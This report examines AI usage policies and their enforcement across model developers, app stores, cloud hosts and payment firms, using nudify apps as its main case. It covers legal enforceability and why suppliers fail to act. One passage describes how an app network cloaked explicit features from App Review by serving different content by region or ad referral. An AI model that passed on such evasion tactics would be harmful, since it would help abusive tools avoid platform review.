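# Written usage policies and their enforcement across the AI supply chain

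## What usage policies are and how they are enforced

An acceptable-use policy, or usage policy, is a supplier's published list of the uses it forbids. Customers accept it as part of a contract or licence, so breaking it gives the supplier grounds to cut them off. AI developers publish such policies, as do companies that AI products depend on, such as cloud hosts, app stores and payment firms. For example, Google's *Developer Program Policy* (2026) bars apps that "claim to undress people" from the Google Play store, and Apple's *App Review Guidelines* bar "overtly sexual or pornographic material" from the App Store. Yet *Dangerous by Design*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, reports that when the group searched Apple's store for "nudify" in early 2026, the results included a photo editor that showed a clothed woman nude from the waist up on request.

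The enforcement gap is the difference between what a policy forbids and what the supplier finds and stops. It is unusually easy to observe with nudify tools (apps, sites or bots that use AI to make a clothed person in a photo appear nude), because anyone with a test photo can check whether one works. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) found that Apple's and Google's app stores had both blocked the search word "nudify" by October 2026, but that other searches still led to such apps. Many other banned uses can't be checked this way. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid academic dishonesty, but a student who cheats may ask for the same essay as a student who wants an example to learn from.

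Klyman's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* describes two main kinds of restriction on the use of AI models. Some cover content, such as malware or pornography, and others cover activities or whole industries, such as surveillance or weapons manufacture. The paper also reports that when Stanford researchers surveyed ten leading developers in 2023, all ten disclosed which uses they permitted and prohibited, but only three disclosed how they enforced the rules.

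### Who can see what

An AI product usually reaches its user through several companies. Each kind of supplier is a layer, and suppliers in different layers can see different information about the customer and cut off different services.

| Layer | What the company can see | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Prompts, uploads and outputs that pass through its servers; the paying account | One answer, or all access to the model |
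| Cloud host | Who rents the servers, and how much computing and traffic they use; normally not the content | The servers |
| App developer | What its own users type, upload and receive; their accounts | A feature, or a user's account |
| App store | The version that the developer submits, the listing, advertisements, in-store purchases | The listing, the advertising, the developer's membership |
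| Web services (domain registrars, delivery networks, sign-in providers) | The site's address, its visitor traffic or its logins | The address, the delivery of pages, or the login button |
| Payment company | The merchant's name and declared business, amounts, refunds, disputes | The ability to take payments |

The app developer can see the most, but that doesn't help when the app itself is built to break the rules. A payment company may see only a photo-editing business with a monthly subscription. The model developer can read users' requests, but only while the model runs on its servers. With an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run, the developer sees nothing after the download and can rely only on the licence. Klyman notes that nobody had yet tested the use restrictions in one common family of such licences in court, and that few people are paid to enforce them.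 Even so, a clear rule can discourage misuse by users who would rather comply.

Some companies operate at several layers of the supply chain. Apple reviews apps, sells the advertisements in its store and takes a cut of in-app purchases, so it has more evidence about an app than it would get from reviewing the submission once.

### One app through the chain

The Tech Transparency Project found the iPhone app Uncensored AI — No Filter Chat by searching for "undress". A tester uploaded an AI-generated photo of a woman in a sweatshirt. The app displayed a notice that xAI, the company behind the Grok models, might process the image. When the tester typed "Show this person topless", the app produced an image of the woman topless.

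At the model layer, the group found that xAI blocked requests of this kind in its own Grok app, so the company had a safeguard in at least one product. Among its competitors, OpenAI forbids "non-consensual intimate content", and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers tools designed to produce it. The app's developer, Masaki Matsushita of Tokyo, told the group "we had no idea it was capable of producing such extreme content" and tightened the app's moderation settings. That reply suggests that xAI had left part of the safeguard for its customer to switch on. Apple's rules prohibited such content regardless of which model produced it.

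The Tech Transparency Project did not trace the app's cloud host or payments. In November 2026, WIRED exposed a network of more than 400 linked apps and domains, and its investigation covered more of the supply chain. *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the investigation at length. Users clicked an advertisement on one of Meta's platforms, installed a harmless-looking app from Apple's or Google's store, reached the explicit tool through a web page that loaded inside the app, and paid with Apple Pay or Google Pay. Meta, Apple and Google all say they enforce policies against harmful deepfakes. The network also relied on the companies that kept its web pages online and the card networks behind the payment buttons. A ban by any of these companies would have hurt the business, but the network kept publishing apps for about a year, at times dozens a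 week.

Suppliers try to extend their reach with flow-down terms, which oblige a customer to impose the supplier's rules on its own users. OpenAI's *Business Terms* make its usage policies part of the contract with companies that build its models into their products. Apple requires any app with user-generated content to filter objectionable material, answer reports and block abusive users. Anthropic's policy is worded more broadly and applies to customers who reach the Claude models through cloud providers or resellers, and to the end users of any product that integrates Claude. Many of those end users will never have dealt with Anthropic, so in practice enforcement depends heavily on the company in between.

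Companies can copy a rule down the supply chain more easily than they can check that anyone follows it. DuoFace, the maker of a face-swapping app, forbids "pornographic" and "indecent" content in its terms of service. When a Tech Transparency Project tester used the app to put a clothed woman's face onto a topless body in a video, the app allowed it without a warning.

### Refusals, bans and lost contracts

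When a model refuses a request, the user does not get that answer but keeps their account. The user may have done nothing wrong, and Anthropic states that running into a block "does not by itself indicate a violation". Klyman distinguishes the usage policy, which governs people, from what he calls a model behavior policy, the rules for the model's conduct. The two overlap only in part. For example, many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to generate rude text.

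A ban stops a user from accessing a service. Model developers can ban users, and business customers can ban their own staff. For example, OpenAI's *Service Terms* allow administrators to suspend people from a company's workspace.

Dropping a business customer is a much bigger step than turning away one user, because the supplier cuts off an entire app, including its honest users, and gives up the revenue. In the Grok case, xAI's own app refused, but xAI's model complied through Matsushita's app, and Matsushita confirmed after the test that the app was still using Grok. A chatbot's refusal in a test is therefore weak evidence of what its maker will do about a paying customer whose product breaks the rules.

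### The steps of enforcement

A rule can be worded too loosely to apply consistently. Apple's guidelines, for example, exclude content that is "just plain creepy". Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's App Review team, writes in a passage that Tsai quotes that he kept the guidelines "gray on purpose", so that reviewers could judge new kinds of apps and bad actors could not use technicalities to get around the rules. That is a fair reason, but loose wording leaves room for disputes over what counts as a violation. The Tech Transparency Project treated an app that put a woman in a bikini as an apparent breach of Google's ban on apps that "degrade or objectify people". Kindroid, the maker of one such app, answered that "swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition". An auditor who agrees with Kindroid will count fewer violations in the same store than one who agrees with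 the Tech Transparency Project.

Detection can happen before or after a product goes live. OpenAI used to require developers to register their applications, but dropped the requirement in November 2022 in favour of monitoring. From November 20, 2026, it again requires prior approval, but only for platforms that give third parties direct access to its models, not for apps that simply run on them. For monitoring, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists classifiers (programs that sort suspect content from the rest), hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files), blocklists and user reports. Staff may then review what these methods flag.

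Apple reviews every app before release, but the network that WIRED exposed shows how a developer can get past that review. Paul Bouchaud, a researcher who analyzed the apps' code, found that each newly installed copy sent the developer's server details such as the user's location and language. The server replied with an instruction to show either the innocent version or the explicit one. One trigger for the explicit version appeared to be arriving through a Meta advertisement, which a reviewer who installs the app in the ordinary way would not do. Apple says the apps complied at review and the developers later changed the web content that the apps loaded, according to 林 (2026) in *日常AI工具暗藏性深偽功能 研究揭廣告與商店審核漏洞*.

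Apple had updated its guidelines against this tactic in October. *Apple's App Store rules now require apps to remove AI intimate imagery* (Rijo, 2026) identifies the relevant provision as rule 2.5.19. Tsai objects that hidden features were already against the rules, and that App Review can only police such deception after the fact. Tsai is surely right that a single inspection before release is not enough. But a store could periodically reinstall approved apps through their advertisements, as a customer would, without changing its rules.

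Once a supplier suspects someone of a violation, it must decide whether the rule applies and how much the breach matters. OpenAI says it weighs legal requirements, severity and past violations. The decision can be too harsh or too lenient, and it matters who makes it. Shoemaker writes that Apple's fraud team used to decide on terminations for dishonest conduct, but that since mid-2026 App Review has issued them itself with no apparent oversight. Reviewers annoyed by a developer's tenth resubmission may then end up judging that developer's honesty. Shoemaker is a former insider interpreting the process from outside the company, but he did examine a relevant termination letter, which cited no app, date or screenshot.

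Possible enforcement actions range from a warning to a permanent ban. Anthropic may also slow an account's use of its service, and OpenAI may stop a user from sharing particular content. Even a correct action may not stop the harm. The Tech Transparency Project found that nudify apps still worked on its test phones after Apple and Google had removed them from their app stores. Delisting an app prevents new downloads but doesn't disable copies already installed. Disabling those would require cutting off the servers or the model behind the app, which a different company often controls.

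Appeals can catch mistaken enforcement only if users know why they were penalized and how to object. OpenAI says it "may" notify a user with reasons. In the 2023 survey that Klyman cites, two of the ten developers gave users a justification when they enforced a policy. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for January to June 2026. Roughly one appeal in ten succeeded, but this overturn rate does not show what share of all bans were mistaken, because most banned users never appealed. Some had broken the rules, and others may have opened a new account instead.

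The last step of enforcement is keeping offenders out, which can also fail when they open new accounts. Anthropic forbids users to get around a ban with another account, and Apple expels developers who try to trick its review process. Rijo reports that Apple terminated 193,000 developer accounts in 2025. But an expelled developer who registers under a new name looks like a newcomer unless the supplier compares something harder to replace, such as a bank account or the developer's code.

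### The basic measures

Prevalence is the share of all accounts, apps or uses that break a rule. Counting bans doesn't measure it, and neither does searching for violations. In April, the Tech Transparency Project searched Apple's store for words like "undress" and found 46 apps, 18 of which could digitally undress a woman. This result shows what a person looking for such apps will find, but not how common they are in the store.

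Detection rate is the share of real violations that the supplier finds. Precision is the share of its enforcement actions that hit real violations. A supplier that bans accounts on slight suspicion will tend to catch more offenders and more innocent people, which raises the detection rate but lowers precision. The supplier's records are a poor guide to the detection rate because they leave out the violations it missed. Someone has to estimate those separately, for instance by checking a random sample of accounts.

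Time to action is how long a violation lasts before the supplier stops it, and the figure depends on the starting point used. Apple removed 19 apps after WIRED gave it the network's domains. That response may look prompt when measured from the tip, but it took about a year from when the network published its first app.

Reappearance is the return of a removed app, site or user under a new name or account. To measure it, an investigator needs evidence that the new app, site or user is the one that was removed. 林 reports that the research group AI Forensics linked 444 app records using configuration data from the network's websites. By September 11, 2026, 27 of those apps were still available on Google Play and 21 in Apple's store.

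## What the written policies say and whom they bind

In April 2024, Klyman compared the usage policies of 30 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products. He looked for binding restrictions in each developer's terms of service, then in the licence of its best-known model, and then in any separate guidelines those documents made binding. Of the 30 developers, 19 were American and 12 released the weights (parameters) of their main model.

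Klyman read the policies line by line and listed every use that any of them forbade. He then reread them and marked which developers prohibited which uses, counting two clauses as the same restriction only if their wording was nearly identical. This produced 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy included 69 of them, OpenAI's 46, Meta's 44, and that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates 6.

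These counts are a poor guide to strictness. All 30 policies banned illegal content, so a short list could cover as much crime as a long one. Only 21 policies explicitly named harm to children or child sexual abuse material, while 26 named misinformation or disinformation, but the other nine developers did not permit images of child abuse by leaving them out. Developers with open weights also named more uses on average than those with private weights (24.5 against 20). One explanation Klyman offers is that open-weight developers give up little by banning a use, since they often can't enforce the ban against individual users.

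The differences matter more for legal uses. Nine developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, banned political content such as campaign material, while Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Eight developers restricted medical advice. Meta's Llama 2 policy banned using the model to operate "critical infrastructure" or "heavy machinery" but defined neither term, so a robotics company that used the model to turn spoken instructions into commands could plausibly have breached it.

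Some restrictions protect the developer's own business. Six developers banned customers from training other models on their models' outputs, and another 16 banned building a competing service, a ban that also covers such training. Other clauses shut out whole industries, though a weapons manufacturer may still negotiate a private contract that allows what the public policy forbids. OpenAI reportedly deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses in January 2024 to make partnerships with armed forces easier. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) lists approval requirements for national security and law enforcement uses, so an outsider who learns of a military customer can't tell whether its use was approved or breaches the policy.

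### Which clauses an outsider can test

Developers have rewritten their policies since Klyman's study. OpenAI's current version took effect on November 20, 2026, and Anthropic's on November 12, so an auditor has to record which version applied on the day of a test. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) attributed an earlier revision to user feedback, product changes, new regulation and "our enforcement priorities", which suggests that a company's enforcement choices also shape its written policy.

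*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) compares clauses from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, quoting versions from 2023 and 2024. Google and Meta used identical words to ban the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession", whereas OpenAI and Anthropic allowed professional advice if a qualified professional reviewed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google banned sexually explicit material, while Meta's clause named only "sexual solicitation".

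All four also placed restrictions on using their models or outputs to build rivals. Meta dropped its restriction in July 2024, with Llama 3.1. OpenAI "clarified" its own in November 2026. ConductAtlas, a website that summarizes companies' terms, reports that Anthropic still forbids training other models on Claude's outputs without its authorization.

Clauses on similar subjects can demand very different evidence.

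| Clause | What an outsider can observe | What remains to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play: apps that "claim to undress people" | The app's listing and advertisements | Very little, if the claim is explicit |
| Google (2023): "Generate sexually explicit content" | Whether the model does so on request | Where "explicit" begins |
| OpenAI (2025): "non-consensual intimate content" | Whether the model makes a nude image from a photo | Whether the person in the photo agreed |
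| Google (2023): impersonation "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive" | The output, and perhaps where it appears | What the user intended |
| AI21 Labs (2024): no automatic posting where more than 100 people may see it | The post | Which model wrote it, whether a person approved it, and the size of the audience |
| Apple: content that is "just plain creepy" | The app | Whether the reviewer finds it creepy |

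The Google Play clause is easy to test because it concerns a public claim. On its own, it would not cover an app that undresses people but advertises itself as a photo editor. AI21's rule includes a number and is the most exact of the six, but an outsider would struggle to check it because whoever runs the posting software has most of the evidence.

Vague clauses leave far more to the enforcer. OpenAI's October 2025 policy, as the website Practice Source quotes it, banned "tailored advice that requires a license" without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". Suppose a tenant pastes an eviction notice into a chatbot and asks how to reply. Before applying the clause, an enforcer has to decide:

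1. whether the answer was tailored advice or general information that happened to fit the tenant's case;
2. whether giving that advice requires a licence where the tenant lives;
3. whether the clause covers a tenant asking for herself, or only a business that advises others;
4. whether a lawyer took part, perhaps in a phone call that left no trace in the chat;
5. whether the lawyer's involvement was "appropriate" if she only skimmed the draft.

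An automated classifier that sees only the chat can help with the first decision but hardly at all with the fourth. Henderson and Lemley report that models did not refuse requests for medical, financial or legal advice, even though their developers' terms restricted it. Some of that leniency is sensible, because refusing every such question would turn away people who have a professional at hand and people who need only general information.

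### What a cloud host passes on

Amazon Web Services sells access to other developers' models through its Bedrock service. In 2024, according to Klyman, it distributed models from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Mistral, AI21 Labs and Stability AI as well as Amazon's own. Amazon has a general acceptable-use policy and a separate policy on responsible AI. A customer who chooses Claude has to follow both Amazon's rules and Anthropic's. If the customer switches to a Llama model, Amazon's rules still apply and Meta's replace Anthropic's.

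Klyman compared the policies of each pair of developers and calculated the share of the 127 restrictions on which they matched, meaning that both policies named the use or neither did. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six on less than 60% of the restrictions. The true differences are probably smaller, since the method can count two clauses as different when they forbid the same conduct in different words.

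A host that wants to enforce all these policies could build separate checks for each developer's models, but Klyman found little evidence that hosts had done so. The host could instead write one policy strict enough to satisfy every developer, but then a customer using Llama might have to obey Anthropic's ban on campaign material, which Meta does not require. Private agreements between hosts and developers may also change the rules, and outsiders rarely see these agreements.

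The simplest option for a host is to give customers the developer's own policy. Databricks, a data and AI platform, keeps a copy of OpenAI's October 2025 policy in its documentation. The copy preserves that version of the rules, but OpenAI has since replaced it, so a host that relies on copies has to keep them up to date. Copying the policy also leaves unclear which of the two companies monitors for breaches.

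### Whom the rules bind in law

A supplier rarely needs to go to court to ban a customer, because it can usually stop serving them. The law matters when the supplier wants damages or wants to stop someone whose access it doesn't control. Henderson and Lemley argue that AI developers are in a much weaker legal position in such cases than their terms suggest.

Contract law is the main source of the policies' legal force. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) found terms attached to all 86 AI tools they examined. Few people read such terms, but most American courts enforce them if the user had reasonable notice. Henderson and Lemley think that many AI companies meet this low standard. For example, Claude users had to accept terms to create an account, and people who downloaded Llama from Meta's official page had to click to agree.

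A contract binds only the people who enter into it. Anthropic's consumer terms make an account holder responsible for everything that happens on the account, including what a friend does with a borrowed password. The terms do not bind a stranger who finds Claude's output online and reuses it.

Most of the obligations also fall on the user. Newman and Sawicki found that the overwhelming majority of the terms let the provider, but not the user, change them at any time, and that a substantial majority excluded negligence claims against the provider. A user would therefore have trouble forcing a company to enforce its own policy. It would be even harder for a woman whose photo someone else puts through a nudify tool, because she has no contract with any of the suppliers. She would ordinarily have to rely on other law.

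Copyright would reach further, because it binds everyone. A software company can license its code on conditions and sue anyone who copies it in breach of them. But this works only if the company owns a copyright, and Henderson and Lemley think AI developers probably own none in what users receive. The US Copyright Office requires a human author, which rules out purely machine-made outputs, and most developers disclaim ownership of outputs anyway.

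Model weights raise a similar problem. Developers choose the training data and methods, but an automated process sets the billions of individual numbers. Weights also function as a procedure for turning inputs into outputs, and American copyright law does not protect procedures. Copyright does protect object code, the ones and zeros of a compiled program, even though people can't read it. Henderson and Lemley distinguish weights from object code because a programmer wrote the source code behind the object code, whereas nobody wrote the weights. Copyright may well protect the software that runs a model, but users can easily switch to other software.

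Without copyright, a developer could still sue for breach of contract, but federal copyright law may preempt the claim. It overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, even when the material has no copyright protection. Courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one federal appeals court held that it generally does not override a simple contract between two parties. In *Genius v. Google* (2022), another court rejected as preempted a lyrics site's claim that Google had broken the site's terms by copying its transcriptions.

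A ban on training rival models resembles the claim that Genius lost, because it restricts copying and reuse. A ban on impersonation or malware is more likely to hold up in court, because it concerns what someone does with the output. Henderson and Lemley therefore expect clauses against competitors to fare worst and some narrow responsible-use clauses to survive. But they also expect companies to be more eager to enforce the clauses against competitors.

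Other scholars differ on parts of this argument. In *Shadow Derivatives*, McCabe (2026) is more categorical about what models learn in training and describes copyright law's response as "not ambiguity, but refusal". *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) also considers copyright in weights unlikely, but notes that there is no settled precedent.

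Atkinson (2025), in *Putting GenAI on Notice*, takes a more favourable view of contract. He argues that a website's terms bind an AI company that sends bots to collect its content, provided that the company has notice of them. He is writing about terms that apply to AI companies, but the same reasoning would help a developer sue a user who knew its rules, though not one who never saw them.

Klyman's more practical answer is that companies tend to avoid legal risk, so they will probably comply with a licence that a court might enforce. That is convincing for a bank or a hospital, but much less so for the operator of a nudify site, who has already decided to ignore several suppliers' rules.

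As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. They considered non-consensual intimate images a perfect test case, because the terms of open-weight image generators such as Stable Diffusion almost universally forbid them. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that misused open models to make such images, but the suit did not depend on the developers' licences.

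### Licences on open-weight models

A licence on an open-weight model has to apply to people the developer has never dealt with, because the developer allows users to pass the model on. Suppose Ana downloads a model from its developer, modifies it and posts her version on another site. Ben downloads that version and builds an app with it, and Carla pays to use the app. The developer may know about Ana, but not about Ben or Carla.

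If the weights had copyright protection, Ben would need permission to copy them, and the licence would be his only source of permission even if he had never agreed to it. Without copyright, the developer may have a contract claim against Ana, who clicked to accept the terms, but not against Ben unless he accepted them too. Carla never handles the weights, so any rules that bind her will probably come from Ben.

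Henderson and Lemley report that people regularly repost models with altered or missing licences, so the terms often get lost. When unofficial copies of the first Llama model spread in 2023, Meta sent takedown notices but eventually gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients contested the notices. Klyman also cites the objection that the standard responsible-use licences don't require someone in Ana's position to enforce the restrictions against someone in Ben's.

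Many open models come with no restrictions to enforce. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, analyzed 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models. Almost 650,000 had a licence, and 12.1% of those licences restricted how people could use the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* reports that 61.4% of the top 500 models had permissive licences. Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, made up 19.2% of the 500. Qwen has a usage policy, but the models' documentation pages don't mention it, so even a conscientious user could miss it.

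McDuff and colleagues write that the tools for tracking whether users obey restrictions are "severely lacking". Software can scan for licensed code, but finding a model inside an app does not show how people use the app. Fingerprints in models or watermarks in their outputs might eventually help trace an image to the model that made it. Someone would still have to find the image and pursue the person responsible, which is hard for a university lab or a small company. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) concludes that responsible-use licences can express expectations but cannot control harm on their own.

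### What the text cannot show

A policy's text does not show how a company enforces it, and the same clause may lead to thousands of bans at one company and none at another. Companies have become somewhat more open about enforcement. Klyman reports that in the May 2024 round of the Stanford survey, 10 of 14 developers disclosed some details of enforcement, up from three of ten in 2023, and seven disclosed whether they gave users reasons. Google disclosed in that round that it had taken no enforcement action under its generative AI policy.

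## Why a company may not enforce its own rule

Google's statement that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy could mean that nobody broke the policy, that Google had not looked for violations, or that it had found some and chosen not to act. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this kind of inaction. More than one can apply to the same company, but they lead to different predictions. For example, a supplier that can't see violations should act once someone points them out, while one that profits from them may not.

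### Limited sight and costly checks

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see into its supply chain. A company generally knows its direct customers and perhaps their customers, but often nobody further away. Suppose a developer sells model access to a reseller, the reseller serves a photo-editing company, and that company's tool ends up inside a nudify site. The developer may never learn that the site exists. *Position is Power* (2025) describes a similar problem with system prompts, the standing instructions that companies give a language model. Several companies in a chain may each add their own, and each sees only what it wrote.

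Suppliers could monitor their customers more closely than they do. Cobbe and colleagues report that AI services typically run few checks, if any, on who their customers are or what they intend. Javadi, Cloete and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'*, note that providers charge by the request and so already keep some records of each customer's use. They suggest searching such records for warning signs. With a face recognition service, a very high request rate might indicate mass surveillance, and repeated searches for one face might mean someone is tracking that person. The billing data already contain the request rate, but spotting repeated searches may require storing images or results. Either sign would justify only a closer look at the customer, since software that sorts marathon photos could also send thousands of faces in a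 day.

Someone has to investigate each suspected violation, and mistakes are expensive. Gorwa and Veale (2023) recount in *Moderating model marketplaces* how GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site, removed the video downloader youtube-dl in 2020 after the American record industry's trade body complained. Following a public outcry and legal advice, GitHub restored the tool and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar complaints.

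A host can judge an AI model by its intended use, by how people have used it, or by what it could do. Gorwa and Veale consider intended use the easiest to judge because the host can read the model's description, but a dishonest developer can make the description sound harmless. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, reportedly had fewer than ten employees in 2023 and relied on uploaders to label models that depicted real people. The company promised in its policy that people would review new images from the labelled models, which gave anyone making abusive images a good reason to leave the label off.

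### Revenue from violators

The best-documented example of a company weighing enforcement against income comes from advertising rather than AI. In 2025, Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters reported on internal documents from Meta, in work reproduced by the Pulitzer Prizes. According to the documents, Meta earned about $7 billion a year from advertisements with clear signs of fraud, and banned advertisers only when its systems calculated at least a 95% chance of fraud. In early 2025, Meta barred the team that vetted suspect advertisers from taking actions that would cost more than 0.15% of company revenue. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the documents gave a selective picture and that the 0.15% figure was not a hard limit.

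This explanation may fit AI suppliers less well. Cobbe and colleagues note that a large provider depends little on any single customer, so one nudify app's fees can hardly explain why a large cloud company doesn't act. A smaller supplier, or one with many such customers, would lose more by cutting them off. App stores also have a direct financial stake because they take a commission on sales. Cloudflare, which speeds up websites and shields them from attack, says in *Thoughts on Abuse* that its problem customers mostly used its free service and that "we don't make a dime off of them". If that is right, Cloudflare had some other reason for keeping them.

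### Waiting for another layer

When many people contribute to an outcome, it may be impossible to hold any one of them responsible. Philosophers and lawyers call this the problem of "many hands", and Cobbe and colleagues argue that supply chains make it worse because the contributors are separate companies. After a nudify app causes harm, the model developer can point to the app developer, who designed the product. The app store can point to the website that delivered the explicit feature, the website's host can say that it only rents out servers, and all of them may be telling the truth. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that a risk may arise only when companies combine their technologies, so that no single supplier created it.

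A company also saves money by waiting for another to act. If any one of four suppliers could shut down a tool, each would prefer that another pay for the investigation and deal with the angry customer. Cloudflare's *Abuse Policy* shows how companies can pass responsibility along the chain without intending to shirk it. Cloudflare forwards complaints to the website's host and owner, gives the complainant the host's contact details, and explains that it cannot remove material from someone else's servers. This works if the host acts on complaints, but the site's owner may have chosen that host because it ignores them.

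Outsiders often can't tell which company to pressure. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that researchers have documented relatively little about which organizations supply which others.

### The risk of knowing

A supplier may be safer if it doesn't look for violations. Javadi and colleagues explain that European law can protect a host from liability for illegal material until the host learns of it, which might lead cloud providers to "play dumb". When they wrote, it was unclear whether AI services qualified for that protection.

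Data protection law also makes enforcement harder. A provider that scans customers' files may come across people's health records or other sensitive data, and it would probably need those people's explicit consent to process them. But it can't ask for consent without finding out who they are, which requires processing the data.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that a developer required to disclose its training data might rationally accept a small penalty for silence to avoid larger copyright or privacy claims. The same incentive could discourage a supplier from publishing, or even keeping, a thorough record of the violations it has found.

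### Rules that work without enforcement

A company can benefit from a usage policy it never enforces. Cobbe and colleagues argue that providers write their service agreements to keep control over customers while disclaiming responsibility for what those customers do. A supplier that bans nudify tools can say that an offending customer broke the contract, and can drop that customer if the association becomes embarrassing. The ban may also reassure investors and the public.

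One clue to whether a company enforces its rules is whether it tells users about them. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* found that only 21.2% of the 500 models it studied mentioned a usage policy on their documentation pages. Many of the others had no policy to mention, so the figure doesn't show how many developers neglect their own. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* may offer a better clue, because it separately assesses whether developers disclose their enforcement methods and their enforcement statistics. A company can describe its methods in a paragraph, but it can report statistics only if it has kept count of its enforcement actions. A company that has these figures might still withhold them because they would help violators or embarrass it.

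### A simple decision rule

Most of these explanations fit into one rule. A supplier acts when

L + R > C + V + W

The left side is what the supplier saves by acting, and the right side is what acting costs. The table applies the rule, using invented numbers, to an imaginary company that sells access to an image model. It has 2,000 business customers, 20 of which run nudify tools. A proposed year of checks would catch 15 of the 20 and wrongly ban five honest customers.

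| Term | Meaning | Before press coverage | After press coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| L: expected legal penalty | The size of a penalty, times how much the checks would reduce its probability | $5 million × 2 percentage points = $100,000 | $100,000 |
| R: reputational loss | The cost of a scandal, times how much the checks would reduce its probability | $4 million × 5 points = $200,000 | $4 million × 40 points = $1.6 million |
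| C: checking cost | Staff and software to find and confirm violations | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| V: lost revenue | Fees from the violators it bans | 15 × $10,000 = $150,000 | $150,000 |
| W: cost of wrongful actions | Lost fees, appeals and compensation when it bans honest customers | 5 × $20,000 = $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Savings against costs** | L + R against C + V + W | **$300,000 against $450,000: do nothing** | **$1.7 million against $450,000: act** |

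The second column shows the company's situation after a newspaper reports that nudify tools run on its model and says it will keep investigating. The same 20 customers behave as they did before, and only the chance of a scandal has changed. A much smaller change would have been enough to make the company act, because it would do so as soon as the checks reduced that chance by more than 8.75 percentage points.

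The rule also predicts what the company will do if partial enforcement is enough. Suppose the newspaper names one tool. Dropping that customer costs $10,000 in lost fees and almost nothing in checking, so the company may ban it and leave the other 19 alone. If reporters then lose interest, R falls and the full programme is no longer worth its cost.

The other explanations change particular terms in the calculation. Poor visibility raises C. If several companies share the blame, L and R fall for each. Where the law penalizes knowledge, checks may increase the expected penalty and make L negative. A reassuring policy may lower R on its own, at least until someone tests it. The calculation counts the treatment of the women in the photos only through the legal penalties and publicity it may cause. It also leaves out the concern that some managers will have for the women.

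In their history of online platforms, Gorwa and Veale conclude that pressure from law, business partners and policymakers generally drives meaningful changes in moderation. But a supplier also learns where to look when a journalist calls, so a quick removal doesn't prove that the company had been ignoring the problem. Cases where the company already had the information are stronger evidence. Meta staff circulated an internal report on the "Scammiest Scammer" of the week, and Reuters found two of five accounts named in one report still running more than six months later. Meta removed both after Reuters asked about them.

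GitHub is a less clear-cut example. It quickly removed copies of DeepNude, an early nudify program, after an outcry in 2019. In autumn 2023, Gorwa and Veale still found several copies on GitHub's topic page for "deepnude". GitHub could have found them with a one-word search, so poor visibility is a weak excuse for leaving them up, but its staff may have had other priorities.

### The case for restraint

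Some suppliers argue that they should enforce their rules less, even if enforcement were free. To check how customers use a service, a supplier may have to read what they send, and most of the people whose data it would inspect have done nothing wrong. A hospital or a law firm could reasonably refuse to buy AI from a supplier whose staff might read its files. Javadi and colleagues expect some customers to object to monitoring for this reason.

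Companies that keep websites online can also argue that enforcement has more severe effects in their case. Techdirt notes that going offline entirely because Cloudflare has withdrawn its services is very different from losing one post on Facebook. Cloudflare, which says its security services protect more than 20% of the web, compares cutting off an offensive site to a fire department refusing to put out fires in the homes of bad people. In a passage quoted in Initial Charge's *Cloudflare's Abuse Policies and Approach*, the company says that after it had twice dropped sites it found reprehensible, authoritarian governments made many more demands that it stop protecting human rights organizations, often quoting its own justifications.

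That experience is the strongest part of the case because it suggests that a power used against the worst customers will attract people who want to use it against others. The digital rights group EFF warns that interventions at this level often harm less powerful groups, and Protect the Stack, a website it launched, stresses that the damage may be hard to undo. A written rule offers only limited protection. In 2023, the model-sharing site Hugging Face removed a model that could make the Chinese leader Xi Jinping appear to sing. Gorwa and Veale report that the site cited a clause against political activities in the underlying software's licence. Hugging Face later said that the rightsholder had requested the removal, but it remained unclear whether official pressure was behind the request.

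The argument applies more to some services than to others. Kiwi Farms, a forum whose users organized harassment, lost Cloudflare's protection in 2022 and replaced it with a modified version of free software, according to EFF. Another piece on EFF's site argues that a company shouldn't claim to be infrastructure if a site can stay online without it. The Anti-Defamation League's *Keeping the Lights On* goes further and criticizes Cloudflare for providing critical services to extremist sites.

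A company can defend inaction much more easily if it never promised to act. Cloudflare said it should not have the power to cut off security services over content. A supplier that publishes a ban on nudify tools has already made the judgment Cloudflare wanted to avoid, so it can't cite neutrality as a reason for ignoring its own rule. It can still cite privacy if finding the violation would require reading private data, but not if the violation is visible in an app's public advertisement.

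### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier can't see the violation | It acts quickly on a precise private tip | It leaves the violation in place after the tip |
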